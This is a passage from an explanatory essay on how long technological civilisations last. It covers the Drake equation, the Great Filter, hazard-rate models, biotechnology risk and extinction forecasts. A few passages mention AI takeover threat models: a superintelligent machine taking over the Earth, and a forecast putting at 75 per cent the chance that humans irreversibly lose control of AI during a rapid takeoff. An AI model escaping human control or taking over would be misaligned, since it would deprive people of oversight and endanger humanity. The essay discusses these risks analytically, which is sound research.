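If every habitable planet produces a civilisation (f = 1), N reaches 1 when L is 5,000 years. With longer lifetimes, the galaxy would have more than one civilisation at a time on average. Since we know only of our own, Rahvar and Rouhani conclude that L is at most about 5,000 years. If only one habitable planet in a thousand produces a civilisation, N is L/5,000,000, and the limit rises to five million years.

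The number of habitable planets matters as much as f. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to ten million plausible, which gives these limits on L:

| Share of planets that produce a civilisation | 100,000 planets | 1 million planets | 10 million planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 years | 5,000 years | 500 years |
| One in a thousand | 50 million years | 5 million years | 500,000 years |
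| One in a million | none | 5 billion years | 500 million years |

Prantzos uses a rate of one new habitable planet every ten years, 500 times the rate of a million planets in five billion years. With f = 1, the same reasoning would limit L to ten years, but our civilisation has already lasted eight times as long. This is a reason to doubt that f is near 1, a value Prantzos calls implausibly optimistic. Rahvar and Rouhani defend f = 1 by arguing that life began early on Earth and that evolution tends to produce greater complexity, so intelligence is only a matter of time.

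They stress that their result is a constraint, not a prediction. Real lifetimes could be far shorter than 5,000 years, and they accept that civilisations may choose not to communicate. A mean of 5,000 years would not be alarming in the near term, since a civilisation with a constant hazard rate would have a 98 per cent chance of surviving the next century. It would matter more for the distant future, because at most one civilisation in 2,000 could last ten million years.

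### From "at most one" to a limit

The limit on L derived from N is weaker than the arithmetic suggests, because N is an expected number, not an actual count. Sandberg and colleagues point out that the chance of an empty galaxy is about e^(−N), which is 37 per cent when N is 1. If civilisations arise independently, the same formula gives the chance that we have no neighbours. Even if we were certain that we had none, we could reject only values of N above about 3, using the same 5 per cent convention that ruled out mean lifetimes below 27 years. With f = 1, the limit on L would then be 15,000 years.

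We know only that we have not noticed any other civilisation. Rahvar and Rouhani estimate that if the galaxy held two civilisations, one travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about 200,000 years to find the other. They accept that lifetimes between 5,000 and about 100,000 years are fully consistent with the silence. So 5,000 years is the lifetime at which we should expect a neighbour, though that neighbour could be far too distant for us to notice.

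We see each star at only one moment of its past, so radio searches today can miss civilisations that broadcast within the past 100,000 years, about the time light takes to cross the galaxy. Suppose a civilisation 30,000 light-years away began to broadcast 40,000 years ago and stopped after two centuries. Its signals passed Earth about 10,000 years ago, when nobody here had a receiver.

Our receivers also have a short range. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that instruments like ours could pick up humanity's ordinary emissions from about 59 light-years away. Prantzos models the galaxy as a simple disc, and a sphere of that radius fills about one part in 18 million of it. Even if all of the million habitable planets had civilisations like ours now, the chance that any was within range would be only about one in twenty.

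How long civilisations could last without our noticing them therefore depends on what we think we would have noticed. The table still assumes a million planets and f = 1, and gives the average lifetime at which we should expect to have noticed one other civilisation. The middle rows use Prantzos's model, in which each civilisation settles a growing sphere of stars for as long as it lasts.

| What we would have noticed | Average lifetime at which we should expect one |
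|---|---|
| Any other civilisation in the galaxy | 5,000 years |
| Settlers whose frontier advances at a tenth of the speed of light | 130,000 years |
| Settlers whose frontier advances at a thousandth of the speed of light | 3 million years |
| Radio emissions like ours | no limit |

Prantzos doubts that settlement could spread faster than a hundredth of the speed of light, because settlers would have to stop and build before sending out new ships. He finds that, at realistic speeds, civilisations would have to last more than about a million years to fill the galaxy between them. The absence of visible civilisations is therefore very weak evidence on whether they typically last a thousand years or a hundred thousand, even if every habitable planet produces one.

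### The Great Filter

*The Great Filter*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), connects the silence to our own future. It starts from the claim that our descendants have a better than one in a thousand chance of spreading through the galaxy and beyond within a million years. Yet none of the billion trillion stars whose past we can see appears to have produced anything that did so. Something must make it extremely improbable that dead matter will lead to lasting expansion, and Hanson calls it the Great Filter.

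He lists nine steps on the way: the right kind of star system, molecules that copy themselves, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, our present stage, and expansion into space. At least one must be very hard. If it is among the early steps, we are lucky to be here and may have a long future. If the early steps are easy, the hard one comes after our present stage, and we should expect to fail at it as nearly everyone else has.

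This is why Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hoped that probes would find Mars lifeless. An example with invented figures shows how the reasoning works. It assumes that the whole filter lies at one stage, and starts with the chances in the second column.

| Where the filter lies | Before any discovery | After finding microbes on Mars | After finding animal fossils on Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
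| Origin of life | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| From microbes to animals | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| From animals to technology | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Still ahead of us | 10% | 20% | 50% |

Microbes that arose independently on a neighbouring planet would show that life starts easily, which would make it more likely that the filter lies at a later stage. Fossils of animals would make an even later filter more likely. The discovery would mean much less if the microbes had travelled between the planets on a meteorite, since life might then have begun only once. Bostrom also notes that a sterile Mars would not prove us safe, because there could be one filter behind us and another ahead.

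A filter ahead of us would have to be very severe. Bostrom argues that collapse followed by recovery could not explain the silence. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, and a civilisation there could have collapsed a thousand times and still reached Earth hundreds of millions of years ago. Asteroids and eruptions would not explain the silence either, because some civilisations would escape them by luck. The best candidate is a technology that almost every civilisation discovers and that destroys almost every civilisation that discovers it. Hanson thinks it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage avoids war or ecological ruin. Even that would only reduce a billion trillion chances to a million billion, so most of the filter would still lie elsewhere. He suspects it lies mainly in biology.

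A filter ahead of us could stop civilisations growing without ending them. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) estimates that settling the galaxy would take 1 to 100 million years. The galaxy's disc is about ten billion years old, and the paper suggests that nobody has settled the galaxy because exponential growth is unsustainable. A society that used resources sustainably might survive for a very long time without ever reaching another star. Hanson and Bostrom both object that this requires every civilisation to refrain from expanding, since a single exception would fill the galaxy. Hanson allows that interstellar travel may be far harder than it looks, in which case we might well survive but would probably never get far from the Sun.

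The difference between surviving and expanding affects how we should interpret a signal from another civilisation. Hanson considers such a signal bad news, and worse the nearer its source, because it would show that the steps leading to radio are easy. But it could be good news about longevity. If the sender's civilisation were a million years old, we would know that technological civilisations can last that long, whatever had kept this one from coming here.

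### Why an early start proves little

Life appeared within a few hundred million years of Earth becoming habitable, but this may not be evidence that the first step was easy. Hanson explains why with the example of a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trying combinations at random. The locks have one to five dials, with ten numbers on each dial. He nearly always fails. The last column shows the average time each lock takes in the rare hours when he opens all five.

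| Lock | Average time without a deadline | Average time when he succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Two dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Three dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Four dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Five dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |

The successful burglar also has about 14 minutes left over, on average. The fifth lock is ten times as hard as the fourth, but a successful burglar spends the same average time on each, because he could not have succeeded otherwise. We are like the successful burglar, since nobody can look back from a planet where intelligence failed to appear. An early step that took a few hundred million years could therefore have had almost any level of difficulty.

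Hanson saw about five roughly equal gaps between major changes in the fossil record and estimated that our ancestors passed seven to nine hard steps. His model predicts that Earth has about 300 million habitable years left. Rahvar and Rouhani cite a limit of up to 1.3 billion years, which would fit better with fewer hard steps.

Biologists still disagree about whether there were any hard steps. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, propose two, the genetic code and symbolic language. The genetic code is hard to start because genes encode the machinery that reads them, and neither is useful without the other. They present this as a conjecture, and cite a rival account by Mills and colleagues in which there were no hard steps and complex life had to wait for Earth's environment to change. If Mills and colleagues are right, f could be large, and the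 absence of visible civilisations would be more worrying.

### Honest uncertainty about the other terms

Most people who use the Drake equation enter a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues use a toy version to show how badly this can mislead. In it, nine unknown factors multiply to give the chance of a civilisation at each star, and each factor is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or about 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. The probability of an empty galaxy is then less than one in 10⁴³. But if we repeatedly draw all nine factors at random from their ranges, 21 per cent of the galaxies come out empty, because sometimes several factors are small together.

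Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with real estimates. Combining values that other researchers had published for each term gave a 30 per cent chance that N is below 1. Their own ranges gave a 52 per cent chance, with a mean N of 27 million and a median of 0.32. These results mainly reflect uncertainty about the origin of life. Nobody knows how chemistry first produced something that could evolve, and a random search for a working protein could take vastly longer than the age of the universe. They set the middle of their range at one origin of life per habitable planet, which is generous, and allowed for uncertainty of dozens of orders of magnitude on either side.

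They next asked how different kinds of silence should change these beliefs.

| What nobody has found | Chance that N is below 1 | Median share of habitable planets with life | Median L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before considering the silence | 52% | 64% | 1 million years |
| Any civilisation around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 9% | 860,000 years |
| Any civilisation within 59 light-years | 57% | 3 in a million | 450,000 years |
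| Any galaxy whose inhabitants use most of its starlight | 66% | 4 in 10¹⁹ | 900,000 years |
| Any sign that settlers ever reached us | 99.6% | 3 in 10³⁸ | 1 million years |

The silence makes life look much rarer but lowers our estimate of L by about half at most. When a product turns out smaller than we expected, we mainly revise the term we knew least about, which here is how often life arises. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is very weak evidence that we will soon die out.

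A simpler example shows how much this depends on uncertainty about how easily life arises. Suppose again that there are a million habitable planets, and that civilisations last either 1,000 years or ten million, with even odds. Life either arises easily, so that f = 1, or is so rare that we are certainly alone. Suppose also that we would have noticed anyone else. If life arose easily and civilisations were long-lived, there would be about 2,000 others, so seeing none rules out that combination but leaves the other three possible.

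| Chance beforehand that life is rare | Chance afterwards that lifetimes are short |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 52% |

Rahvar and Rouhani's limit belongs in the top row, and Sandberg and colleagues' result belongs nearer the bottom. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the earlier terms to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding independent life on Mars might do that, so their result makes the present silence harmless but leaves in place Bostrom's worry about such discoveries.

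A harder objection comes from the self-indication assumption (SIA), which treats our existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Neither calculation above uses our existence in this way. Far more civilisations arise if life starts easily, so SIA makes it almost certain that life does start easily, which puts us in the top row. SIA, which cancelled the doomsday argument, therefore supports the pessimistic reading of the silence. Neal's method of conditioning on all our memories has a similar effect. SIA's supporters can avoid this conclusion by dropping the assumption that we would have noticed other civilisations, which is reasonable given the short range of our receivers. Supporters of the self-sampling assumption need not favour easy life, provided that the universe is large enough to contain observers whether or not life starts easily.

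### Whom would we meet first?

Civilisations that last longer have more chances to be around when somebody looks. Kipping and colleagues compare them to the trees in an old forest. Trees that live for a thousand years might be only 1 per cent of all those that ever sprout but 10 per cent of those standing on any given day. If the chance of detection is proportional to lifetime, and lifetimes are exponential with mean τ, the distribution among detected civilisations is

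(L/τ²) × exp(−L/τ)

and its mean is 2τ. On average, a civilisation that we detect will therefore last twice as long as a typical one, and it will also be twice as old when we find it. Kipping and colleagues calculate that our first contact will probably be with a civilisation older than ours as long as their upper limit on τ is more than about 2.7 times our own age, or roughly 215 years for a civilisation aged eighty. They acknowledge that the result would reverse if civilisations became much harder to detect as they aged.

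Balbi and Grimaldi show that it also depends on the shape of the distribution of signal lifetimes. Long-lasting transmitters need more energy and maintenance, so they expect short-lived signals to be far more common. They assume the number of signals that last L years falls as L^(−α), for L between one year and a billion, where a larger α means fewer long-lived signals. If signals arise at a steady rate, the chance of detecting one is proportional to L, so the exponent for detected signals is α − 1 instead of α.

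| α | Share of all signals | Share of detected signals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal for each order of magnitude | Nearly all very long-lived |
| 2 | Mostly short-lived | Equal for each order of magnitude |
| 3 | 95% last under about 4.5 years | 95% last under 20 years |

The Lindy effect leads to the last kind of distribution if a signal's expected future is proportional to its age. Balbi and Grimaldi prove that α must then exceed 2. With α = 3, the first signal that astronomers detect will probably be brief. If instead the median future is proportional to age, α need only exceed 1. Gott's rule corresponds to α = 2, so anyone who accepts it should have no idea whether the first signal will have lasted ten years or a hundred million.

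Brief signals are hard to detect, however. With α above 2, about ten billion emitters, or one a year, must have appeared during the galaxy's history for one to be within our reach today. *Longevity is the key factor* reports that one detectable sign today within 1,000 light-years of Earth would require about ten million signs that last a thousand years each, ten thousand that last a million years, or ten that last a billion. In each case, the number of signs multiplied by their duration is roughly the age of the galaxy. That region contains about ten million star systems, so even if every one had once held a thousand-year civilisation, we should expect to see only one. The lack of detections is therefore evidence mainly against long-lived signs, and many short-lived ones could have existed.

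### Signs that outlive their makers

A sign of technology can outlast the people who made it. The Voyager, Pioneer and New Horizons probes are leaving the solar system and could last for millions of years. Wright and colleagues add that technology can spread to places that life has not. Earth is the only planet in the solar system with obvious signs of life, but when they wrote in 2022, human spacecraft were working at Venus, Mars and Jupiter.

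This separation can turn the pessimistic argument round. Return to a million planets with f = 1, and suppose that every civilisation dies after 300 years but leaves machinery that stays visible for 100 million. The galaxy would then hold about

100,000,000/5,000 = 20,000

sets of ruins at any moment, although on most days nobody would be alive to tend them. If astronomers could rule out such ruins, we could not explain their absence by saying that civilisations die young. We would have to suppose that few civilisations arise, or that most die before they build anything so durable. Search results so far do not rule them out, since most ruins would be faint and thousands of light-years away.

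### Is humanity a guide to the others?

Wright and colleagues think that people give L a small value mainly because they are gloomy about humanity. Astronomers who search for signals try not to assume that aliens share human motives, and the same caution should apply to human failings. Even if humans went extinct, another species might later build a technological society and add its own years to Earth's total, since intelligence, tool use and social life are common among animals. Earth may have less than a billion habitable years left, but machines could keep working elsewhere in the solar system for several billion.

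The fate of other civilisations may also be a poor guide to our own. Bostrom argues that if almost all civilisations at our stage had failed, we would have no reason to expect to be luckier. That would be right if we knew only that we had reached this stage, but we know more about ourselves than that, and how the others had died would matter a good deal. If most of them had lived on small planets and exhausted their metal ores within a few centuries, we would learn very little from their deaths about our chances of avoiding a nuclear war.

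## Does a past rate apply when technology changes the danger?

An insurer can use last year's deaths to set this year's premiums because people die of much the same causes each year. But a technological civilisation keeps changing the dangers it faces. Nuclear weapons added one in 1945, and advances in biology may soon add another. Other inventions have made people safer, such as vaccines against diseases that once killed millions, and NASA has shown that a spacecraft can change an asteroid's orbit. If the dangers keep changing, a past rate may not apply to the future, and there may be no single rate to estimate.

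We can still calculate the chance of survival when the hazard rate changes. We add up the rates for all the years to get the cumulative hazard, H, and

P(survival) = exp(−H)

Fifty years at a hazard of 1 per cent a year add 0.5 to the total hazard, H, and so do a hundred years at 0.5 per cent. A civilisation that faces both periods has a 37 per cent chance of surviving, the same as after a century at a steady 1 per cent. Our survival since 1945 is therefore evidence only about the total hazard over those eighty years, not about future hazard.

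### Two futures from one record

Suppose the hazard rate has been 1 per cent a year since 1945. It might stay there for ever, or it might drop in 2145 to one in a million a year, perhaps because people have learned to control their weapons.

| | Danger never falls | Danger falls in 2145 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting from 1945 to 2025 | 45% | 45% |
| Chance of another century after 2025 | 37% | 37% |
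| Median time left in 2025 | 69 years | 69 years |
| Chance of another 1,000 years | 0.005% | 30% |
| Expected time left in 2025 | 100 years | 300,000 years |

The expected time in the last column is so long because civilisation has a 30 per cent chance of reaching 2145 and would then last another million years on average. The median is the same in both columns because it falls before 2145.

The record was equally likely in both futures, so it is not evidence for one over the other. Someone who thought them equally probable in 1945 should still think so today and in 2145. After that, civilisation would have to last another 300 years before the 5 per cent test that earlier ruled out very short mean lifetimes also ruled out the permanent danger.

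### The time of perils

Many people who worry about human survival believe in something like the right-hand column. Sagan imagined that on many worlds, science gives a species the power to save and to take lives on a huge scale. Some civilisations limit what they may do and survive what he called the time of perils, and the others perish. In the film of his novel *Contact*, an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, begins *Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI* with that scene. The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the related idea that we live at an unusually influential moment, the "hinge of history".

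Estimates of the present danger are often high. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) by 2100 at one in six. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50 per cent chance of collapsing by then. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 19 per cent for the risk of human extinction by 2100.

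In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad points out that such estimates fit badly with hopes of a long future. If the risk in every century is r, the expected number of future centuries is

(1 − r)/r

At a constant risk of 20 per cent a century, humanity's expected future is four centuries. Halving the risk in this century alone adds only half a century on average, because the risk returns to 20 per cent in the next. Anyone who thinks the risk is 20 per cent now but still expects humanity to have a very long future must therefore think the risk will soon fall a long way. The table applies Thorstad's formula for a time of perils, with a risk of 20 per cent a century until that period ends.

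| Length of the time of perils | Chance of surviving it | Expected future if the risk is then 1% a century | If it is 0.1% | If it is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 64% | 6,500 years | 64,000 years | 640,000 years |
| 500 years | 33% | 3,500 years | 33,000 years | 330,000 years |
| 1,000 years | 11% | 1,400 years | 11,000 years | 108,000 years |
| 2,000 years | 1% | 510 years | 1,500 years | 12,000 years |
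| 5,000 years | 0.001% | 400 years | 400 years | 410 years |

If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, how long civilisations survive depends almost entirely on how safe the world becomes afterwards. Later safety hardly matters if the period lasts fifty centuries, because almost no civilisation would survive that long.

### Why would the danger fall?

People who think the present risk is high usually do so because new technology is so destructive. Thorstad objects that future technology will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. He examines three reasons for expecting it to fall.

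Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser. Sagan wrote that we had become powerful "without becoming commensurately wise". Thorstad replies that neither explains why wisdom would grow quickly or how it would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. Uniting the world would also have a limited effect, because a country with 5 per cent of the world's people already bears a twentieth of the harm from a global catastrophe. A world government would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent one as that country does.

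Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and eruptions, but Ord puts natural risk over a century at only one in ten thousand. Thorstad doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would stop a superintelligent machine able to take over the Earth.

He takes the third reason, an economic one, more seriously. Some economists think that countries pollute more as they first grow rich and less once they are rich enough to care about clean air. In 2020 Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the risk of extinction might rise and then fall in the same way. Thorstad objected that Aschenbrenner's model treated consumption as the source of danger, when most of the worry is about technology. He also doubted that money could always buy safety, because safety technology can itself be dangerous. Ord, for example, fears that people could use asteroid-deflection technology to steer an asteroid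 towards the Earth.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, answer the point about consumption with a new model. The hazard rate now rises with the level of technology, A, and with a policy choice, x, which runs from 0 to 1. A lower x means more spending on safety or more bans on risky methods:

hazard ∝ A^α × x^β, consumption = A × x

With exponents of 1 on technology and 2 on x, for example, the hazard doubles if technology doubles and policy stays the same. If people then cut x by 29 per cent, the hazard returns to its original level and they consume 41 per cent more than before. If they halve x, they consume no more than before and the hazard falls to half its original level. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and their lives are worth more to them, so at some level of wealth they choose to give up a lot of consumption for safety.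 The hazard then rises, peaks and falls, even though every new technology is dangerous in itself.

The model shows that a time of perils could end without any great gain in wisdom, but not that ours will, because it assumes a planner who weighs safety against consumption for everyone. As Thorstad notes, each real government bears only a fraction of the global harm and would prefer that others pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth could raise the risk if policy fails badly enough.

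In a comment on the online post *The discount rate is not zero*, Carl Shulman, a researcher on humanity's long-term prospects, lists ways the risk could approach zero within a few centuries. They include cheap and widespread detection of germs, local production that could regrow after a disaster, and AI systems that enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction. Others have since used the list to answer Thorstad, though Shulman offers little evidence of how likely these developments are. He also argues, independently of the list, that even a 50% chance of the risk approaching zero would make the expected future nearly as long, in orders of magnitude, as certainty would.

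The two futures in the first table show why. If the danger has only a 10 per cent chance of falling in 2145, the expected future is about 30,000 years. At 1 per cent it is 3,100 years, and at one in a thousand it is 400. Disagreement about a constant rate has the same effect. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, while the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought this at least ten times too high. Stern's rate gives a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years, and a rate ten times lower gives 37 per cent. If both are equally credible, the chance is about 18 per cent, almost all of it from the lower rate.

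So Thorstad and Shulman can both be right. Nobody has shown that the risk will fall by a factor of hundreds, but it might, so we can't rule out a very long future. Their disagreement greatly affects the expected length of civilisation's future but makes no difference to the next hundred years. The median is the more useful figure for judging whether civilisation is likely to survive the next few centuries.

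### Dangers that last and dangers that happen once

A yearly rate suits a continuing danger, such as nuclear arsenals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that stopping all technological progress would not protect humanity from that kind of danger, because a hazard rate that stayed for ever at any level above zero would eventually make a catastrophe certain. In their example of a disaster that sends the world back to 1924, the yearly risk might be lower, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. Getting through a dangerous stage faster would help. At a risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of survival is 14 per cent over two centuries and 37 per cent over one. In the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

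Other dangers arise when somebody tries an invention for the first time, and the total risk doesn't depend on how quickly the inventions come. If each of ten inventions has a 2 per cent chance of destroying civilisation when first tried, the chance of surviving all ten is 82 per cent, whether people try them over twenty years or two thousand. A yearly rate would then depend on how fast people invent things as well as how dangerous the inventions are.

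*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates these two dangers in the case of AI. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given ability in the world, and it grows with each month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing down adds months of state hazard without removing any steps. A pause stops the steps for a while, but the state hazard continues. But a month of safety research can lower the hazard of every later system, which is a reason to hope that the danger will fall. According to the paper, nobody has measured how much hazard such research removes.

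*Extinction risk and longtermism* adds that some suspected dangers may not exist. If nobody can build a superintelligent machine, nobody will ever die because of one. Whether one can be built is a single uncertainty, so spreading the risk evenly over the years makes a long future look less likely than it is.

### Counting the people who could end it

Some researchers borrow no rate at all and instead calculate a lifetime from a particular way for a civilisation to end. The physician John Sotos does this in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. He calls the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation E, and the yearly chance that any one of them does so P. The chance of lasting y years is then

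(1 − P)^(E × y)

and the mean lifetime is just under 1/(E × P). Today Sotos puts E at about two, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. He expects biotechnology to raise it enormously, since a doctor who can repair genes can also damage them.

To see how far it might rise, he searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which roughly 180,000 appeared on five or more papers. He had no such data for P, so he tried different values.

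| People able to end civilisation (E) | Mean lifetime if P is 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50,000 years | 5 million years | 500 million years |
| 10,000 | 10 years | 1,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 180,000 | 7 months | 56 years | 5,600 years |
| 1 million | 5 weeks | 10 years | 1,000 years |

Sotos concludes that civilisation's median survival time is decades to centuries, even with optimistic values of P, and suggests that biotechnology could be Hanson's Great Filter. But his only measured input is the number of people who have written about genetics, and he says that far fewer engineer organisms. He also assumes that the first attack always succeeds, arguing that defenders would have to detect the germ, design a remedy, and make and deliver perhaps billions of doses before the disease took hold. This is a good argument that defence is hard, but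 it doesn't show that every attack would succeed.

Our uncertainty about P is also a reason to be less pessimistic than Sotos. He says that letting P vary around its mean would shorten the lifetime. That is true if some people are more dangerous than others, because one determined attacker is enough to end a civilisation, but not if we are unsure how dangerous people are in general. Suppose E is 180,000. If P is certainly 1 in 10 million, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is about one in 66 million. If P is equally likely to be 1 in 5 million or 1 in a billion, its average is almost the same, but the chance of surviving is 42 per cent.

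The record also cannot settle the value of P. Two leaders have held this power for most of eighty years, and by the 5 per cent test each could have had a nearly 2 per cent chance of using it in any year.

Sotos built on an earlier model by Joshua Cooper, which allowed people to survive attacks. Cooper's model gave each of ten billion people a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of releasing a germ that killed about half the population. Humanity lasted 8,000 years on average before its population fell below 4,000. Taken literally, these numbers mean a thousand attacks in the first year. No industrial society could have lasted through that, so the 8,000 years must describe scattered survivors.

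### Simulated collapses

Unlike Sotos, Blanco and colleagues, whose simulations introduced the duty cycle, also model recovery. They ran each of their ten imagined futures 200 times. In seven, civilisation collapsed in every run. In "Big Brother is Watching", a surveillance state short of resources, it collapsed about ten times in the thousand years. It never collapsed in "Golden Age" or "Out of Eden", and in "Transhumanism" it avoided collapse in about two-thirds of runs.

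Blanco and colleagues took the growth rates of technology from an earlier study of the same scenarios and chose the other inputs to fit each scenario. Several results follow directly from those choices. "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden" never collapse because they use up no resources and face no hazard. The high-risk "Sword of Damocles" scenario has a hazard rate of one in 200 a year, so its first collapse comes after about 200 years on average.

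The simulations are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. Blanco and colleagues changed one input at a time and found that two usually mattered most: how fast a society uses up its resources, and what share of them it gets back after a collapse. In the "Ouroboros" scenario, where society repeatedly declines and regrows, a society that gets back 15 per cent of its resources or less collapses three times in a thousand years, while one that gets back 60 per cent collapses once. This is a reason to build stores such as the seed vault on Svalbard, in the Arctic, which holds over a million samples. But the model brings every society back after a delay, so it can't include a catastrophe from which nobody recovers, and it may understate the importance of wars and engineered diseases.

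### From five years of births to extinction

Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, used much better data and reached the most precise date. They divided the number of children under five in the world by the number of adults aged 15 to 44. This ratio fell by 7.5 per cent between 2019 and 2024, from 0.197 to 0.183. They then assumed that it would keep falling by 7.5 per cent every five years and that death rates would not change.

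| Year | World population |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.1 billion |
| 2074 | 7.6 billion |
| 2124 | 2.8 billion |
| 2174 | 363 million |
| 2224 | 17 million |
| 2324 | 1,694 |
| 2394 | 0 |

Using United Nations figures and assuming that the decline never slows, Swanson and Tayman project that the last person would die in 2430. By 2174 there would be one small child for every 57 adults of childbearing age, compared with one for every five or six now. Swanson and Tayman measured the population at each age, although many countries register births poorly, and they acknowledge that their projection allows for no uncertainty.

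The forecast extrapolates 370 years from five years of data, which include the Covid-19 pandemic. If births instead settled at 1.84 per woman, the level the United Nations expects in 2100, extinction would be about 5,000 years away, by a rough calculation with thirty-year generations. Fertility might also recover. In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, an online discussion that David Mathers opened in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt argues that selection will probably raise fertility eventually, presumably because people who want large families leave more descendants. The forecast's curve of world population reaches zero in 2394, and an earlier curve reached infinity in 2026. Both extend a real trend far past the point where people would change their behaviour.

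### When direct evidence should outweigh a base rate

Evidence about a particular danger should move our estimate away from the past rate. Asteroids at least five kilometres across hit Earth about once in six million years, so the chance of an impact this century is about 1 in 60,000. If astronomers reported one on a collision course, we should raise that estimate.

| Evidence | How many times likelier if an impact is coming | Chance of impact this century |
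|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 | 1 in 60,000 |
| A few nights of rough observations | 1,000 | 1.6% |
| Years of precise tracking | 10 million | 99.4% |

The base rate still matters a great deal after a few nights of tracking, when most such alarms would be false, but it hardly matters after years of tracking. Direct evidence should outweigh the base rate once it is strong enough to overcome the long odds against the event.

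We rarely have evidence about a new technology as good as the tracking data for an asteroid, but the base rate is also less reliable, because no past case includes the danger. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. It recommends that analysts systematically imagine catastrophes and refine the scenarios, because nobody can assign a probability to an event they have not thought of.

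A current estimate for AI shows how hard it is to combine a past rate with the danger from new technology. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI at 75 per cent during a "full-speed takeoff", when AI improves very rapidly. That is a cumulative hazard of 1.39, higher than the 1.2 in the first table for civilisation between 2025 and 2145.

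The estimate applies only if such a takeoff happens. Someone who thinks a takeoff has an even chance this century, and sees no danger of losing control without one, would put the risk this century at about 38 per cent. She might also doubt the estimate itself. Suppose she would put the risk during a takeoff at 1 per cent, because no invention has yet ended civilisation. If she gives the forecasters a one in ten chance of being right, the weighted average of the two estimates is 8.4 per cent. If she gives them an even chance, it is 38 per cent. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead, with equal weights, gives 15 per cent. The weighted average makes more sense if one account of the danger is right and the other wrong, and the mean of the odds if both are rough measurements of the same thing. Her doubts lower the figure a good deal, but they can't bring it near 1 per cent unless she is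 almost certain that the forecasters are wrong.

The eighty safe years should not reassure her, because no AI of this kind existed during them. Tests of real systems and of the methods for controlling them would be better evidence. She should also check which event a forecast refers to. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that people who quote a probability of doom usually mean human extinction this century, and sometimes extinction if AI comes to outperform people at all economically valuable work. Loss of control is a different event. People might survive it, and machines might keep the factories running, in which case a technological civilisation of some kind would continue.

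For a danger that people can name and study, such as nuclear war, the best estimate will usually come from direct evidence about weapons, crises and safeguards. For dangers that nobody has thought of, there is only a general rate from the whole record. With the Jeffreys prior, eighty safe years give a risk of 1 in 162 for next year. That figure already covers every danger of the period, including nuclear war, so adding a separate estimate for nuclear war would count that risk twice.
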